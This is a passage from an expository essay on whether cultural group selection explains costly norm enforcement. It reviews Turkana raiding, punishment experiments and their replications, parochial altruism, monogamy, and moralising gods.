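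Mathew spent nine and a half months in the field between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, she worked in a town near the ethnic border because raids made the surrounding settlements too dangerous. Nomads came there from up to 50 kilometres away to trade, water their animals or see relatives. In interviews, 118 men of fighting age described 88 recent raids.

Sometimes a few men go on a stealth raid to steal poorly guarded animals, which is fairly safe. In the larger raids, which Mathew and Boyd call force raids, an average of 315 men from many settlements set out expecting a battle. Each man has about a 1% risk of being killed, so about three die in a typical raid. The raid also brings in about 11 cattle per man, compared with three from a stealth raid.

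A man who joins a force raid but hangs back in the fighting lowers his own risk, and with 314 others present, his hanging back hardly changes the result. Mathew and Boyd found that cowardice and desertion happened often and that the community punished them with anything from criticism to fines and collective beatings. A man's age mates do the beating. They are a close group, born within four to seven years of one another, who herd and raid together.

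Most of the raiders were not kin and did not see one another every day, so kinship and ordinary reciprocity don't explain such large armies well. It is harder to say how much the punishment matters, because enforcement and cooperation occurred together and there were no similar Turkana raids without enforcement to compare these raids with. The cattle also give a man a reason to join a raid, but not to fight in the front.

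Critics answered that the punishers were acting in their own interest, because a coward endangers the men who fight beside him. Defenders of cultural group selection reply that self-interest can't explain punishment in an army of hundreds. If a coward's 1% risk of death fell evenly on the other 314 men, each man's own risk would rise by only 0.003 percentage points, too little to motivate him to punish the coward. Matthew Zefferman and Mathew think this problem becomes serious in warfare once there are about three dozen fighters. But the risk does not fall evenly. The men who stand nearest the coward, and who will have to raid with him again, are probably his age mates, and they are the ones who beat him. Deciding between the accounts would require knowing whether a man who joins in the beating ends up better or worse off than an age mate who stays out of it.

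#### Opinions about those who do not punish

Mathew (2017) partly addressed this question in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*. She told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who sees another man behave like a coward. The warrior punishes the other man in one version and does nothing in another. She then asked the participants whether the warrior had done wrong, and whether they would criticise him, punish him, refuse to help him or refuse to have him marry into their family.

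The 70 people who heard these two versions disapproved far more of the warrior who did nothing. Sixty people heard about a warrior who punished too harshly or who beat an innocent man, and they disapproved of him even more. Participants also tended to think a punishment wrong if one man had decided on it alone, or if the punishers came from outside the group responsible. When a punished man hit back, 38 participants judged him more severely if he had deserved his punishment.

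If the Turkana act on these opinions, a second-order free rider may lose help or a marriage, so punishing is in a person's own interest. The conformism that Henrich and Boyd proposed would then be unnecessary. People would punish those who fail to punish, as in the theory that Henrich and Boyd compared to a mathematical trick. Mathew thinks this need not lead to an endless series of further punishments, because the coward and the man who lets him off provoke the same moral feelings.

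However, she heard of no case of anyone directly sanctioning a second-order free rider. She suggests that these free riders may be rare or hard to detect, or that subtle consequences are enough to make men comply because punishing is less of a burden than fighting. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence so far is about how people say they would treat a hypothetical man.

#### Enforcement in other societies

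The Turkana may also be unusual. *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes the most common kind of small-scale warfare as a surprise raid that men join voluntarily and often drop out of before it starts. A few enthusiasts may do much of the killing. Among 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60% had done so only once, while a small group had taken part in more than ten. The private motives of the most eager men can be enough to sustain such raids, so the community has little need to punish the rest.

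*Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, a survey of ethnographic documents about 131 societies, found violations of norms about warfare in only 6.9% of the documents, compared with 59% for adultery. Physical punishment appeared in 38%, loss of property in 35%, execution in 34% and damage to reputation in 25%. Ethnographers may have seen few battles, so the warfare figure could be too low. The survey is good evidence that punishment is widespread, but a record of a beating doesn't show whether the man who gave it was the victim's brother, a chief or an uninvolved neighbour.

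In *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice* (2022), Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield recorded 444 offences among the Mentawai, horticulturalists in Indonesia, and found no direct punishment by third parties. Victims usually demanded payment for themselves, and outsiders helped by mediating. This is what the critics would expect, since the people who took action stood to gain by it. But most of these offences had a particular victim, while cowardice in battle harms the whole army. Victims can enforce rules against theft and adultery for their own benefit, but that does not explain how a group could enforce a duty to fight.

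The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that the costly individual punishment seen in laboratory games is rare in small societies. Bowles, Boyd and colleagues replied in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly* that people punish together and still bear a cost. Punishment among the Turkana fits that description better than it fits the games, in which each player usually decides alone.

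In daily life, people often avoid confrontation. According to *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, people who thought an offence more morally wrong wanted above all to exclude the offender, and were more likely to avoid him or gossip about him. Both demand much less of people than a fight. This resembles Panchanathan and Boyd's model, in which people enforce a norm by refusing to help offenders and nobody has to make a sacrifice.

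### Moving to a group that punishes

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran an experiment with 84 participants, in seven sets of 12, who played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, players chose between a group with sanctions and one without. The members of each group then played a public goods game with 20 tokens each, in which the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6. Everyone then received 20 more tokens. In the group with sanctions, a player could use a token to add one to another member's earnings or take away three. Players saw the average results of both groups before choosing again.

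In an experiment that let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without, 63% at first chose the group without. By the last round, 93% were in the group with sanctions, where they contributed nearly everything. Henrich (2006) treated the experiment as a test of equilibrium selection, because people could leave a group where cooperation had collapsed for one where punishment sustained it.

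With only seven sets of players, a single set with a large difference in the opposite direction could have made the results statistically insignificant. In 2023, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues reported an exact replication in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, with 1,008 participants, 144 at each of seven European universities. Each pair of figures in the table gives the group with sanctions first, then the group without.

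| | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Average contribution, last round | Average earnings, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 |
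| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |

The main result held by every criterion in five of the seven places. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings was in the same direction but too small to be statistically significant. The players' initial dislike of sanctions did not replicate. In all seven places, more than half chose sanctions from the start.

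In every laboratory, members of the group with sanctions earned less in the first round and for several rounds afterwards. In the original experiment they averaged about 37 tokens before the fifth round, compared with nearly 43 in the other group. They caught up because nothing could remove their group in the meantime. A village that lost as much through its members' quarrels might break up or fall to its neighbours before it benefited.

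The experiment showed fairly clearly that groups with enforcement can attract members away from groups without it, but it did not show that anyone upheld the norm at a loss. In a full group of 12, a free rider gains 17.3 tokens by keeping his 20, because he would get back only 2.7 if he put them in the pot. Taking 17.3 away from him costs the punisher six tokens. If this turns him into a full contributor, every member gains 2.7 a round, so even a lone punisher recovers his six tokens by the third round. The punisher would do better still if somebody else had paid, but punishing is better for him than letting the free rider carry on.

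In an army of 315 with the same rules, punishing a free rider would cost the punisher seven tokens and return only a tenth of a token a round, so he would need about 70 rounds to recover the cost. Self-interest therefore explains punishment well in groups the size of the experimental ones, but poorly in groups the size of a Turkana raid. Lo Iacono and colleagues ask whether cooperation would be easier or harder to sustain this way in larger populations.

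#### Copying the people who earn most

Other experimenters gave players information about one another but no way to punish. In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (2017), Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West found that such information never raised contributions to a public good and usually lowered them. Contributions were lowest when players could see what successful people had done. Players preferred to copy those people, who had given less, rather than the most common behaviour. In 2021, Burton-Chellew and West analysed 237 public goods games and concluded that learning from one's own earnings best explained how fast cooperation declined.

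These results count against the idea that conformism protects cooperation, at least among strangers in a short game. They do not contradict the two-group experiment, because after its first rounds, players who sought high earnings found them in the group that cooperated.

### Punishing when groups compete

If competition between groups shaped the human readiness to punish, people might punish free riders more when their group faces a rival. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, tested this with Dutch students who played online in groups of six. Each student had €2 to keep or put into a group account, and a contribution brought every member €0.60. Eighty students played in groups with no rival. The other 42 played in groups that competed with another group for a €43.20 bonus, which the experimenters divided between the two groups according to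 how many members of each had contributed.

Everyone then had one opportunity to punish. Taking €0.30 from another player cost €0.10, and the game then ended, so a punisher could not gain from anybody's later behaviour. Players spent an average of €0.17 on punishing defectors when they had no rival group and €0.39 when they had one. Spending on punishing cooperators stayed between €0.04 and €0.07.

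The difference fits the prediction, but the evidence for it is weak. It was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.041), but less certain once Rebers and Koopmans accounted for members of the same group having seen the same decisions (p = 0.074). They still counted it as a confirmation because they had predicted its direction. Competition also did not raise contributions significantly (53%, compared with 40% and 43% in two versions of the single-group game), though it had raised them from under 40% to 70% in a pilot without punishment.

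Students' expectations of one another explained more. Those who thought others would spend a lot on punishment spent a lot themselves, and this link was enough stronger under competition to account for the whole effect. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model of coordinated punishment assumes that people wait for support before punishing. But Rebers and Koopmans asked about expectations only afterwards, and some students may have assumed that others behaved as they had. The researchers accept that their results cannot distinguish between the accounts. People whose ancestors depended on their group for survival would also have evolved to care more about slackers in wartime, even without competition between cultures.

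#### Competing firms

Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele (2018) looked for a similar effect among employees in *The origins of human prosociality*. Where competition is fierce, firms whose workers shirk should lose out, so the surviving firms should have more cooperative norms, and their workers should learn to trust people. The researchers found that people in more competitive industries trusted others more. Trust also rose in American states where banking deregulation had increased competition, and among people who moved to more competitive industries. In a laboratory experiment, people assigned to groups facing more competition also became more trusting.

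The evidence from the states and the movers is much stronger than a single comparison of industries would be, because it shows trust changing after competition did. But trust is only indirect evidence about costly norms, and the study did not measure whether anyone paid to enforce one. In the laboratory, trust rose within a session even though no group went bankrupt and no new group took over its norms. People therefore seem able to adjust to competition by themselves, which could also explain some of what happened in the firms. Cultural group selection would be easier to recognise if the researchers had followed the firms that closed and shown that their norms were less cooperative.

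### Punishing for one's own benefit

In *What Are Punishment and Reputation For?* (2012), Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides, Eric Pedersen and John Tooby designed a game in which a person who wanted to maintain a norm would behave differently from one who wanted better treatment. Players had some information about their partners, could cooperate or defect, and could pay to punish.

Players used others' bad reputations mainly to protect themselves, by cooperating less with people likely to cheat them. They seldom paid to reform a defector who threatened only others, although someone who upholds a norm should punish people with a reputation for breaking it, whether or not he will deal with them again. They cooperated more readily with defectors they had punished than with those they had left alone, as if the punishment had opened a negotiation.

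Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to distinguishing between the accounts, because the researchers looked for situations in which the predictions conflict. In each situation, the players behaved as the critics predict. But the players interact in pairs, so a punisher can hope to change how a particular partner treats him. The experiment therefore doesn't show why people enforce norms in a raid or an irrigation scheme.

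*Do humans really punish altruistically?* (Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough, 2013) tested whether people punish offences against strangers. The experiment was designed to remove features of the usual games that might encourage punishment. Victims of unfair treatment still punished, but witnesses did not. Witnesses felt more envy of the unfair person's gains than moral anger. People asked to imagine the situation predicted that they would be angrier than real witnesses were. This casts doubt on studies in which participants decide in advance what they would do or respond to stories about imaginary warriors.

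### Comparing societies

In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2006) ran such games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including foragers, herders, farmers and city dwellers. In one game, the first player divided a sum of money with a second, who had no say. A third player had half as much money and could give up a fifth of it to reduce the first player's money by three times what he gave up. He would never learn who the others were, and he decided in advance which divisions he would punish.

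In every population some people paid to punish unequal divisions, and more did so as the divisions became less equal. The amount of punishment varied greatly between populations. In populations that punished more, people also gave more in a separate game where nobody could punish them. Henrich and colleagues had expected to see this pattern if norms and people's motives had evolved together.

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010) reported a second round of research, on 15 populations. People divided money more equally in places where they bought more of their food, which the researchers used as a measure of contact with markets. Members of a world religion were also fairer on some measures. People in larger communities punished more, which would make sense if gossip and reputation can keep order in a small village but not in a town.

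Both studies test whether fairness towards strangers depends on what people have learned or comes from shared instincts and so is much the same everywhere. The large differences between populations are evidence against a uniform instinct that misfires with strangers. Self-interest could still explain them, because people who live by trade have more to gain from a habit of fair dealing. The studies also do not follow any population over time, so they cannot show whether fair groups replaced unfair ones or people became fairer as they began to trade.

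Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, raise a further difficulty for cultural group selection, which should make people generous to members of their own group and perhaps hostile to outsiders. A player who knows nothing about an anonymous partner has no obvious reason to treat him as a member of that group. Defenders of the theory can reply that players take part in their own village or university and assume that the others come from there too. But then it matters whom players think they are dealing with, and most games leave this unclear.

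#### Villages of the same people

Most comparisons of this kind included only one or a few communities from each culture. For *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011), Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace therefore studied 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Villagers played a public goods game for money. The researchers also observed how much salt, which is scarce and valuable there, villagers took for themselves when others had to share what was left.

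The villages differed about as much as whole societies had in earlier studies. Age and social network size helped predict people's contributions in the game, while village size and the number of adult sisters living in the village helped predict what they did with the salt. Lamba and Mace concluded that behaviour depended at least partly on people's circumstances, and doubted that the Korwa had a stable norm of cooperation that selection between cultures could act on.

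Chance produces some of the spread in any study of this sort. Suppose individual contributions have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and 25 people play in each village. Village averages will then have a standard deviation of about 5 points even if everybody follows the same norm, and among 16 villages the highest and lowest averages will typically be almost 18 points apart. Lamba and Mace found significantly more variation than chance would produce, but a chance spread between small samples can still look like a difference between cultures, whether the samples come from one people or from 15.

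In 2012, Henrich, Boyd and other researchers from the cross-cultural project published a reply, *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*. Raihani and Bshary sided with Lamba and Mace, and they cite further studies that found large differences within one culture. The Korwa results weaken the inference from a difference between two villages to a difference between two cultures. They matter less to the theory of cultural group selection, which allows villages to have their own norms and compete. The link between a village's behaviour and its circumstances is the serious problem for the theory. If a village becomes more cooperative whenever it shrinks or more sisters stay at home, its behaviour will not persist long enough for competition to select it.

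Some people may keep a norm for a long time without enforcement. Mathew's *CV* lists a study in which Yan, Boyd, Mathew and others attribute a norm about dividing the harvest to a desire to follow tradition rather than to social policing. This would support the older, conformist version of the theory more than the version based on punishment.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Players sometimes punish those who contribute the most. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter named this behaviour and showed that it was widespread. They ran the same public goods game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which a player could pay one token to take three from another.

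In Boston and Melbourne, players punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had. In Athens, Muscat and some other cities, they punished high contributors nearly as much as low ones. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to under 6 in Athens. Punishment of high contributors, called antisocial punishment, was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms of civic cooperation, such as disapproval of tax evasion.

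The theory that people punish because it helps their group predicts none of this. Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour is consistent with it, because a group could have a norm against giving too much, but the claim would also have been consistent with the opposite result. Self-interest explains part of it more directly. Someone who has lost tokens to punishment may take revenge on the likely punishers, who are usually high contributors. But revenge can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch students could punish only once, before anyone could retaliate, and they still spent a few cents on punishing cooperators. Some people may punish cooperators because they want to earn more than their neighbours or dislike looking bad beside them.

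Mathew suggests that antisocial punishment is common in laboratories because the players come from societies with courts and police, where informal rules about who may punish have fallen out of use. The differences among the 16 cities don't fit this well, since players punished cooperators least in some of the countries with the strongest courts. Her evidence from the Turkana supports a different explanation, based on how the game is designed. The Turkana disapprove of men who punish alone, too harshly or without cause, and of men who retaliate against a deserved beating, whereas the usual laboratory game lets every player do all of these things in secret. Groups that restrict who may punish, and for what, should suffer less antisocial punishment, so competition between groups could favour these restrictions as well as punishment itself.

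## Which norms competition between groups favours

Enforcement can stabilise almost any norm, so competition between groups mainly affects which norms last. Some costly norms benefit the group, such as a duty to fight in its defence. Others benefit outsiders at the group's expense, such as a ban on killing prisoners. A few harm both the group and its members, who follow them only because they would suffer for refusing.

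The group of 50 described earlier could enforce contributions to the common pot or the burning of food. Its members could also make one another give the food to a neighbouring group of 50 that enforces nothing. The table compares average earnings per member under the three norms, after the cost of punishment.

| What the group enforces | Its own members earn | The neighbours earn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
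| Contributing to the common pot | 3.8 | 0 | +3.8 |
| Burning food | −1.1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Giving food to the neighbours | −1.1 | 1.0 | −2.1 |

A group survives competition by doing better than its rivals, so a norm of giving food to a rival group is worse for it than a norm of burning the food. Both norms leave the group worse off, so if they also leave the individuals who follow them worse off, they cannot spread, however much groups differ. Punishment can maintain such norms in a group that already has them, but that group will tend to do worse than its rivals.

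Generosity to neighbours can still benefit a group if they return it. Suppose harvests fail in different years, so that food worth 1 to a group with plenty is worth 3 to a hungry one. If both groups give, their members gain about 1.9 each on average instead of 0. But a group that takes without giving gains about 3, so each group needs a way to respond to a neighbour that does not give back. Two hunters deciding whether to share face the same problem.

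### How long harmful norms last

Competition removes a harmful norm only as fast as groups fail because of it. Suppose 90% of groups have such a norm, and 12% of those groups break up each generation, compared with 10% of groups without it. If the surviving groups divide to fill the gaps, the norm takes 196 generations, or about 4,900 years, to fall to 10% of groups. If the norm doubled the risk of breaking up, from 10% to 20%, this would take about 930 years. When every group in a region has the norm, competition among them cannot remove it. A harmful norm can even spread, because conquerors bring all their customs, including those that did not help them win.

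People can sometimes abandon a harmful norm much faster by agreement. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie described how this happened with foot-binding in China, which had lasted about a thousand years. Parents bound their daughters' feet because men would not marry women with natural feet, so no family could safely stop alone. Around 1900, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom then disappeared from many places within a generation. This fits the critics' view that people change rules they can see are hurting them, although it took them centuries. Some reformers also wanted to strengthen China against foreign powers, so competition between countries may have helped persuade people.

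### Altruism and war

When groups compete by fighting, a norm of self-sacrifice may spread together with hostility to outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007) call this combination parochial altruism. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, they ask how it could evolve when both parts put a person at a disadvantage within the group.

In the simulation, each person is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which is shared among all 26 members of his generation in the group, so he gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, for a total of up to 0.026. Selfish, tolerant people therefore do best within any group.

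Every group meets another in each generation. A meeting turns hostile 19% of the time if 90% of the people in each group are tolerant, and 75% of the time if only half are. Only hostile altruists fight, because the other hostile people will not risk their lives for the group. A hostile meeting is more likely to become a war when one side has many more fighters. If fighters make up 60% of one group and 30% of the other, a hostile meeting has a 30% chance of becoming a war. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, 75% of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children take their place.

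In the simulation, neither altruism nor hostility could survive without the other. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. War in the warlike state killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of one estimate for early humans based on archaeology and ethnography.

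Parochial altruists, who fight for their group, make a sacrifice because they would expect to have more children if they were selfish or tolerant, even allowing for their group's better chance of winning. They spread because evenly matched groups avoid war, so groups with many fighters mostly fight groups with few. When the groups with many fighters win, their children replace the losers.

Tolerance also survives in this simulation, but only where it benefits the tolerant person. People who make sacrifices for their group and are friendly to outsiders remain rare in both states. This result partly reflects how Choi and Bowles set up the competition. They fixed the size of groups and left out migration toward altruistic groups, so altruism could help a group expand only through conquest. If a cooperative group could also grow by producing more food or attracting migrants, altruism might spread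 without hostility.

Choi and Bowles's simulation is about genes, but they say there is no evidence that genes of this kind exist. They add that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders, so applying the theory to modern behaviour would require including learning. In their results, parochial altruism is less common when groups are larger or migration is higher, because both make groups more alike. Customs can keep groups different despite migration, so a cultural version of the model might work under a wider range of conditions.

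*Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, which reports field experiments around sectarian riots in Northern Ireland, uses such models to predict that greater altruism towards one's own group during a conflict should go with less altruism towards the other. An earlier experiment in Papua New Guinea fits this prediction. People there gave more to members of their own language group and punished outsiders more severely for treating those members meanly. However, *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* reports mixed evidence on whether the two tendencies go together across small-scale and industrial societies. Turkana raids show both tendencies, but the Turkana are only one example.

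### Monogamous marriage

About 85% of the societies that anthropologists have described allow a man to have several wives. Rich and powerful men benefit most from this, and they have usually had the most influence over the law. Yet many of the largest and most unequal societies forbid it. *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, 2012) explains the ban by competition between societies. If this explanation is right, the ban is one of the cases that best separate the two accounts, because it strengthened societies while restricting the men in charge.

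Polygyny can leave many men unable to marry. Imagine a society of 20 men and 20 women in which the 12 highest-ranking men marry. Five of them take a second wife, two of those five take a third, and one of those two takes a fourth. Eight men, or 40%, are left without a wife. Henrich and colleagues expect such men to commit more crimes, because they have little to lose by taking risks. They also expect married men who can still look for another wife to spend less on their children. Competition for brides should also lower the age at which women marry and encourage men to control their wives and sisters. A ban on polygyny should therefore reduce crime, increase saving and make children healthier. Societies with the ban would prosper, and others would copy them or lose ground to them.

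The evidence that marriage makes men less likely to commit crimes is fairly good. One study followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school until the age of 70 and found that they were 35% less likely to commit a crime while married than while unmarried. In China, provinces introduced the one-child policy at different times, which let economists compare places with more and fewer surplus men. A rise of 0.01 in the ratio of men to women went with a 3% rise in property and violent crime. But this surplus came from parents' preference for sons, so the Chinese data do not show that polygyny creates a surplus of unmarried men.

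Henrich and colleagues used a score for how common polygyny was in each of 157 countries. Going from almost no polygyny to widespread polygyny was associated with 13 to 27% more unmarried men, and countries with more unmarried men had more crime. They warn that the score is crude and that comparing whole countries cannot establish causes.

#### Do polygynous societies have more unmarried men?

In *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out* (2025), Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato checked the same step with censuses from 30 countries in Africa, Asia and Oceania. They found no clear evidence that places with more polygyny had more unmarried men. In nearly half the censuses, areas with more polygyny had fewer unmarried men, and in less than 10% they had more, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Does polygyny really exclude vast swaths of men from marriage*. In the American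 census of 1880, unmarried men were less common in the western counties with Mormon polygyny than in other western counties, the Midwest or the Northeast, though Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato found them more common in those counties than in the South.

When a population is growing and men marry younger women, some men can have two wives without leaving anyone single. In the highly polygynous countries that Henrich and colleagues describe, a man's first wife is on average 6.4 years younger than he is. If the number of births grows by 3% a year, there are about 121 women in the younger age group for every 100 men in the older one, so about a fifth of the men could have two wives. The example of a society of 20 men and 20 women leaves out this age gap and population growth. Gaddy and colleagues also suggest that polygynous societies put more pressure on men to marry.

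Deng (2026), in *Polygyny's marriage squeeze is real but temporary*, objects that Gaddy and colleagues counted how many married men had more than one wife, but not how many wives each had. Censuses may also miss polygynous marriages when wives live in separate dwellings. He thinks polygyny makes young men wait longer to marry, even if most eventually do. In *Reply to Deng* (2026), Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato answer that this effect disappears where polygyny is uncommon enough for every man to find a wife, and that it does little to explain violence. A delay could still matter for Henrich and colleagues' argument, because young men commit much of the crime in most societies. But it would affect far fewer men than the 40% in their example.

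#### Land and inheritance

Monogamy may also have served the interests of rich families. Where land is scarce, even a rich man may want few legitimate heirs, because a farm loses its value if it is divided among the sons of several wives. In 2026 Šaffa, Jaeggi and colleagues compared this explanation with group competition, using data on nearly 200 societies and allowing for their common descent. *Monogamy evolved because of competition over inherited wealth, not to stabilize societies*, a summary from the University of South Bohemia, reports that they found monogamy closely associated with private ownership of farmland and with conditions that make land scarce, but found only weak and inconsistent signs that it reduced violence or increased cooperation. *Monogamy arose due to inheritance, not due to social stability*, a second summary from the university, adds that monogamy arose repeatedly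 outside the Indo-European world, which makes a local cause such as land more plausible than the spread of a single European custom.

*Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* offers another individual-level explanation for monogamy, based on 29 populations. In unequal farming societies, few men are rich enough to support several wives, and each additional wife adds less to a very rich man's number of surviving children. This explains why most marriages are monogamous, but not why a law should stop the few men who could afford more wives. Sexually transmitted disease might help explain the law. In the simulation in *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy*, such diseases become a heavier burden as groups grow, and groups that punish polygyny can benefit.

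Present evidence favours land inheritance as the origin of monogamy, but imitation explains how far the norm spread. Japan banned polygyny in 1880, China in 1953 and India in 1955, as their governments tried to emulate the West. They were also adopting Western technology and institutions, so it is hard to tell whether monogamy had contributed to the success they admired. Nobody has yet shown that monogamous societies outcompeted others because of the norm.

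Henrich and colleagues expect competition to favour monogamy among complex societies with trade, standing armies and skilled occupations. Where groups win by constant raiding for land, slaves and women, having many frustrated young men may be an advantage, and competition could favour polygyny instead. This seems to be what the theory implies, and it means that a norm's effect on the people who live under it is a poor guide to whether competition will preserve it.

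### Gods who punish wrongdoing

*The cultural evolution of prosocial religions* (Norenzayan, Henrich and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar argument about belief in gods who watch people and punish those who wrong one another. Many small societies have gods who care about rituals and taboos but not much about theft or lying. In a large society of strangers, people can often cheat undetected, so fear of a god may keep them honest when gossip cannot. The god's punishment also takes no effort or risk from believers, which reduces the problem of second-order free riders. Norenzayan and colleagues think that groups with such beliefs could cooperate on a larger scale, and so grew and converted or displaced other groups.

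Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested part of this in 2016 by asking 591 people from eight communities around the world to privately divide coins between a distant stranger of their own religion and either themselves or a local member of that religion. Participants gave more to the distant stranger if they believed their god was more punishing and knew more about people's thoughts and deeds. This supports the idea that religion can extend cooperation beyond a village, but it does not show that people became kinder to those of other faiths, or that the belief helped societies grow.

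In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019), Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues tested whether complex societies or moralising gods came first. They analysed 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years, using Seshat, a database of what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. Societies had mostly become large and complex before moralising gods appeared in the record, and complexity grew more slowly afterwards. The researchers concluded that belief in such gods did not cause the growth of complex societies, though it might have helped to hold diverse empires together.

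Bret Beheim and colleagues (2021), several of whom had worked on the 2016 paper with Norenzayan, found a serious problem with this analysis. For 61% of the entries, nobody knew whether people had believed in moralising gods, and Whitehouse and colleagues had treated the belief as absent in all of them. If a people had worshipped such a god for 500 years before anyone there could write, the analysis would date the belief only from the first written records, by which time the society was probably already complex. When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown entries, the order reversed and moralising gods tended to come first. But almost no confirmed absences remained in the data, so the reversed result is not good evidence for Norenzayan's theory either.

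Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the article in 2021 but still defended its conclusion. Some of them then joined Peter Turchin and others in a new analysis of Seshat, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2023), which used more detailed measures of religious belief. They again found that belief in moralising supernatural punishment had not driven the growth of social complexity. Warfare and the resources to support it seemed to explain the rise of both.

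This would be a problem for the claim that moralising gods made large societies possible, but not for cultural group selection in general. If belief in such gods helped states survive wars, competition could have spread the belief without making any state larger. Rulers might equally have promoted a religion that made their subjects easier to govern, as the critics would expect. These explanations are hard to tell apart using the database because it contains little evidence of what ordinary people believed, especially in the earliest periods.

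Joseph Watts and colleagues (2015) avoided some of these gaps by comparing 96 Austronesian societies and using the family tree of their languages to reconstruct the past. Belief in broad supernatural punishment, such as by ancestral spirits, tended to come before political complexity, but belief in a moralising high god did not. A society may therefore benefit from believing in supernatural punishment without a single powerful god, which fits a weaker version of Norenzayan's theory.

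### What people in 60 societies praise

Societies rarely seem to condemn bravery or generosity, even if punishment could stabilise norms against them. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of conduct: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting others' property. They found 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly because it showed that he was not afraid of others.

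Boyd and Richerson's claim is about behaviour that punishment could sustain in a single group, while Curry and colleagues describe norms that have survived in many. Competition between groups could explain the difference, because a group that punished bravery or sharing would probably not last long. But individual interest could also explain most of these norms. People benefit directly from help to kin, returned favours and secure property, and powerful people benefit from deference. Only bravery and helping the group are hard to explain this way, and even they can earn a person a good reputation. Curry and colleagues themselves treat morality as a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and some of those solutions do not require competition between groups.

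The search also could not show how common useless or harmful norms are, because Curry and colleagues looked only at whether people approved of cooperative conduct. A society could praise all seven kinds of conduct and also require foot-binding or ruinously expensive funerals. The result is still good evidence that people rarely condemn cooperation as such. The list also omits fair treatment of outsiders. A society that respects property among its own members may praise a man as brave for robbing its neighbours.

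### Norms that protect outsiders

Many people accept norms that protect outsiders, so the theory must explain where these norms come from. The easiest to explain are those that bring the group something in return. The Rendille approve of cooperating with the Samburu, whose goodwill they need, and communities that share wells in a drought may need the same help the next year. Such norms last only as long as the outsiders remain useful or dangerous.

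A group can also extend its norms to more people. The Turkana ban on raiding other Turkana covers nearly a million people, most of whom will never meet. Purzycki's experiment suggests that religions can extend norms to believers in distant countries. A group that treats newcomers well may also attract more of them. Large groups usually have an advantage over small ones, so competition could favour both practices. But both protect people by making them members, and those who remain outside may be no safer than before.

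Akdeniz and van Veelen describe how commitment to a moral norm could evolve without competition between groups. A trader who would never cheat, even when he could get away with it, sometimes loses money. But if others can recognise that he is committed to honesty, they will trust him with deals they would refuse to anyone else, and he may gain overall. This could explain honesty towards foreigners he will meet only once, but not mercy to a helpless prisoner, who has no deal to offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen also point out that commitment can evolve even when it harms the common good. A man known for taking revenge whatever the consequences may get his way more often, even though each act of revenge leaves both sides worse off.

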